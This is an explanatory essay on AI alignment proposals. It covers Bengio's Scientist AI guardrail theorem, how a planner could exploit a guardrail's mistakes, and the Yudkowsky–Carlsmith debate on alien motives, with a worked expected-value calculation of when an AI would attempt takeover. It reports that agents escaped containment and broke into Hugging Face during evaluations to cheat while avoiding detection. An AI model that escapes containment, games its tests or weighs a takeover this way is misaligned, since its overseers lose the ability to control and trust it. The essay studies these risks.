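Bengio and colleagues' theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above an acceptable level even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar losses. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

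The proof is short. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor serving as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all of them.

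The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the size of the figure, which the paper presents as an illustration, depends almost entirely on that assumption. One misconception, such as the belief that agreeing with unhappy people is always harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors had that misconception, 1% would be dangerous. Training is meant to include plenty of questions about safety, which should expose a misconception this broad but would be less likely to expose one that affected only a rare kind of conversation.

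LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says its argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not honest mistakes, larger agents built around the Predictor, or people who deliberately use it to do harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the accident. An honest Predictor would not stop such a group and might help it plan.

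### Progress and criticism

According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, but training a system as large as the leading models would cost billions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and testing the main components at scale. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have since provided 300 million Canadian dollars.

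The system is much less advanced than the theory. Bengio and colleagues' July paper sets requirements for the step that turns ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but gives no finished method for doing it. It also leaves the main experimental tests to future work. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Scientist AI as something researchers were building.

Critics doubt that Scientist AI will arrive in time, or that customers will want it, because companies are selling agents. In response, Bengio proposes building an agent out of the Predictor. A program can use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then choose the best one. Wiblin recalled that people once criticized the proposal because it seemed too easy to turn a safe predictor into an agent. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist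 AI* argues that the approach would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

The danger is that a planner searches for the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A single harmful plan would almost certainly be stopped, but a planner that searches a million harmful plans for the best score will find about 100 that pass. Bengio wants the Predictor to estimate its confidence in each answer, so that the guardrail can reject plans when confidence is low. This would help with low-confidence mistakes, but a planner could still find the mistakes the Predictor makes with high confidence.

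Wiblin also asked why the big companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as more honest. Bengio replied that they were too absorbed in short-term competition to try a different approach, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero now says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Companies will be hard to persuade of that until a trained system performs well compared with ordinary models.

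### Would alien motives be fatal?

Conjecture and LawZero both assume that the kind of mind a designer builds matters a great deal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods don't let designers choose. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people came to want many other things and invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs a similar mix of strange drives. In their view, such an AI would most want a world containing almost nothing that people value, and a superintelligent AI could bring that world about.

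Carlsmith thinks AI motives may well turn out to be alien. Carlsmith calls motives human-like if they are built from human concepts, which is a much weaker condition than wanting what people want. An AI that wanted only to fill the universe with paperclips would have human-like motives in this sense, as long as it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do.

Carlsmith also accepts that pushing a slightly wrong long-term goal to the extreme would probably ruin the world. But by the same reasoning, an AI with perfect long-term goals would take over too, because it could do more good in control. Human-like goals would improve what happened after the takeover without preventing it. Carlsmith would therefore rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

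The AI should refuse an action because of what the action is, not because it has calculated the results. Someone who is honest in this sense will not lie today even to avoid telling five lies next week. An AI of this kind would accept being switched off, even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards.

Such refusals may not need exactly human concepts. An AI might care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in all its training but differs in some odd cases. It could still be honest whenever it mattered, just as two honest people can disagree about unusual examples. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which label most new photographs of cats correctly although they don't see cats as we do. Asking a classifier for the most cat-like image possible would be a much harder test of its concept, and Carlsmith thinks refusing bad actions is more like labelling photographs.

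Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI has many drives, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting something is not enough to make it worth attempting. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 10, failure at −5, and the act of going rogue at −3. If a takeover has a 20% chance of success, its value to the AI is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 3 = −5

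so the AI would not try. If success were certain, the value would be 10 − 3 = 7, and the same AI with the same scruples would take over. Carlsmith's reply is therefore much stronger for AIs of intermediate ability, which is where Carlsmith mainly applies it. Carlsmith hopes to get enough help from those AIs to find a safer way of building the next ones.

### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith agrees that alien motives make an AI harder to predict. If designers knew that an AI applied the idea of honesty exactly as people do, they would have one good reason to trust it in a new situation. Without that knowledge, they need some other reason.

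Other difficulties would remain even if the AI's motives were human. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying, just as a planner may find the plans that a guardrail wrongly approves. Rules need enough weight to hold when the stakes are high, but not so much that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful. Customers will also want some AIs to pursue goals over years, which gives those AIs a reason to seek power. An advanced mind may also tend strongly to resist a life of taking orders. Carlsmith calls reliance on AIs with strange drives extremely scary and wants other options before anyone builds a superintelligence.

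In the book's supporting material, Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it had no way to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom, so that the AI they released would be no smarter than the one they had tested.

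That plan requires developers to keep an AI contained while they test it. In July 2026, after Carlsmith wrote the essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Bengio says agents in that year's incidents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection.

These incidents support part of Carlsmith's view. Cheating on a task is an understandable aim, and the agents did not need alien goals to do damage. But Carlsmith had also hoped that if more capable AIs followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of the time, people could safely get a lot of useful work from them. That hope depends on AIs refusing to do things like breaking out of a test to improve their score, and these agents did not refuse. It is unclear whether human-like motives would have helped, since people also cheat on tests.

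### Human-like enough to cause alarm

Seth Herd, who has written about the safety of brain-like AI, gives in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* a different reason to favour human-like agents. He notes that people know from experience that humans can be deceptive, unpredictable, determined and sometimes dangerous, the same properties that worry researchers about advanced AI. If AI agents seemed more like people, the public might understand the danger without following a technical argument.

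This would help only if the agents became common before they were capable enough to take over. Herd expects early ones to make strange mistakes and pursue their goals in inhuman ways, which would alarm people while there was still time to act. Memory would strengthen the effect, because an agent that remembers last week seems more like someone. Herd also thinks campaigners for AI rights could ally with people who fear AI, since neither group wants companies to create a new species carelessly.

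Herd holds this view only weakly, because better agents might also speed up AI development. Herd also warns against concluding that a human-like AI would be as harmless as most humans. People have inborn mechanisms that make them care about each other, but according to Herd these are weak or missing in the 5–10% of people whom others consider sociopathic or psychopathic, and in every AI built or designed so far. That range is higher than Sanz-García and colleagues' estimate for psychopathy, but the warning doesn't depend on the exact figure.

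One reader objected that some people have already fallen in love with chatbots, and that more human-like ones could make the public less worried. Herd replied that this would blind some people, but that others would notice the alarming things AIs do or lose their jobs to them. The objection still seems serious. Companies have a strong incentive to keep behaviour that makes an assistant seem like a friend and to train away behaviour that frightens customers, who would then see very little of the danger.
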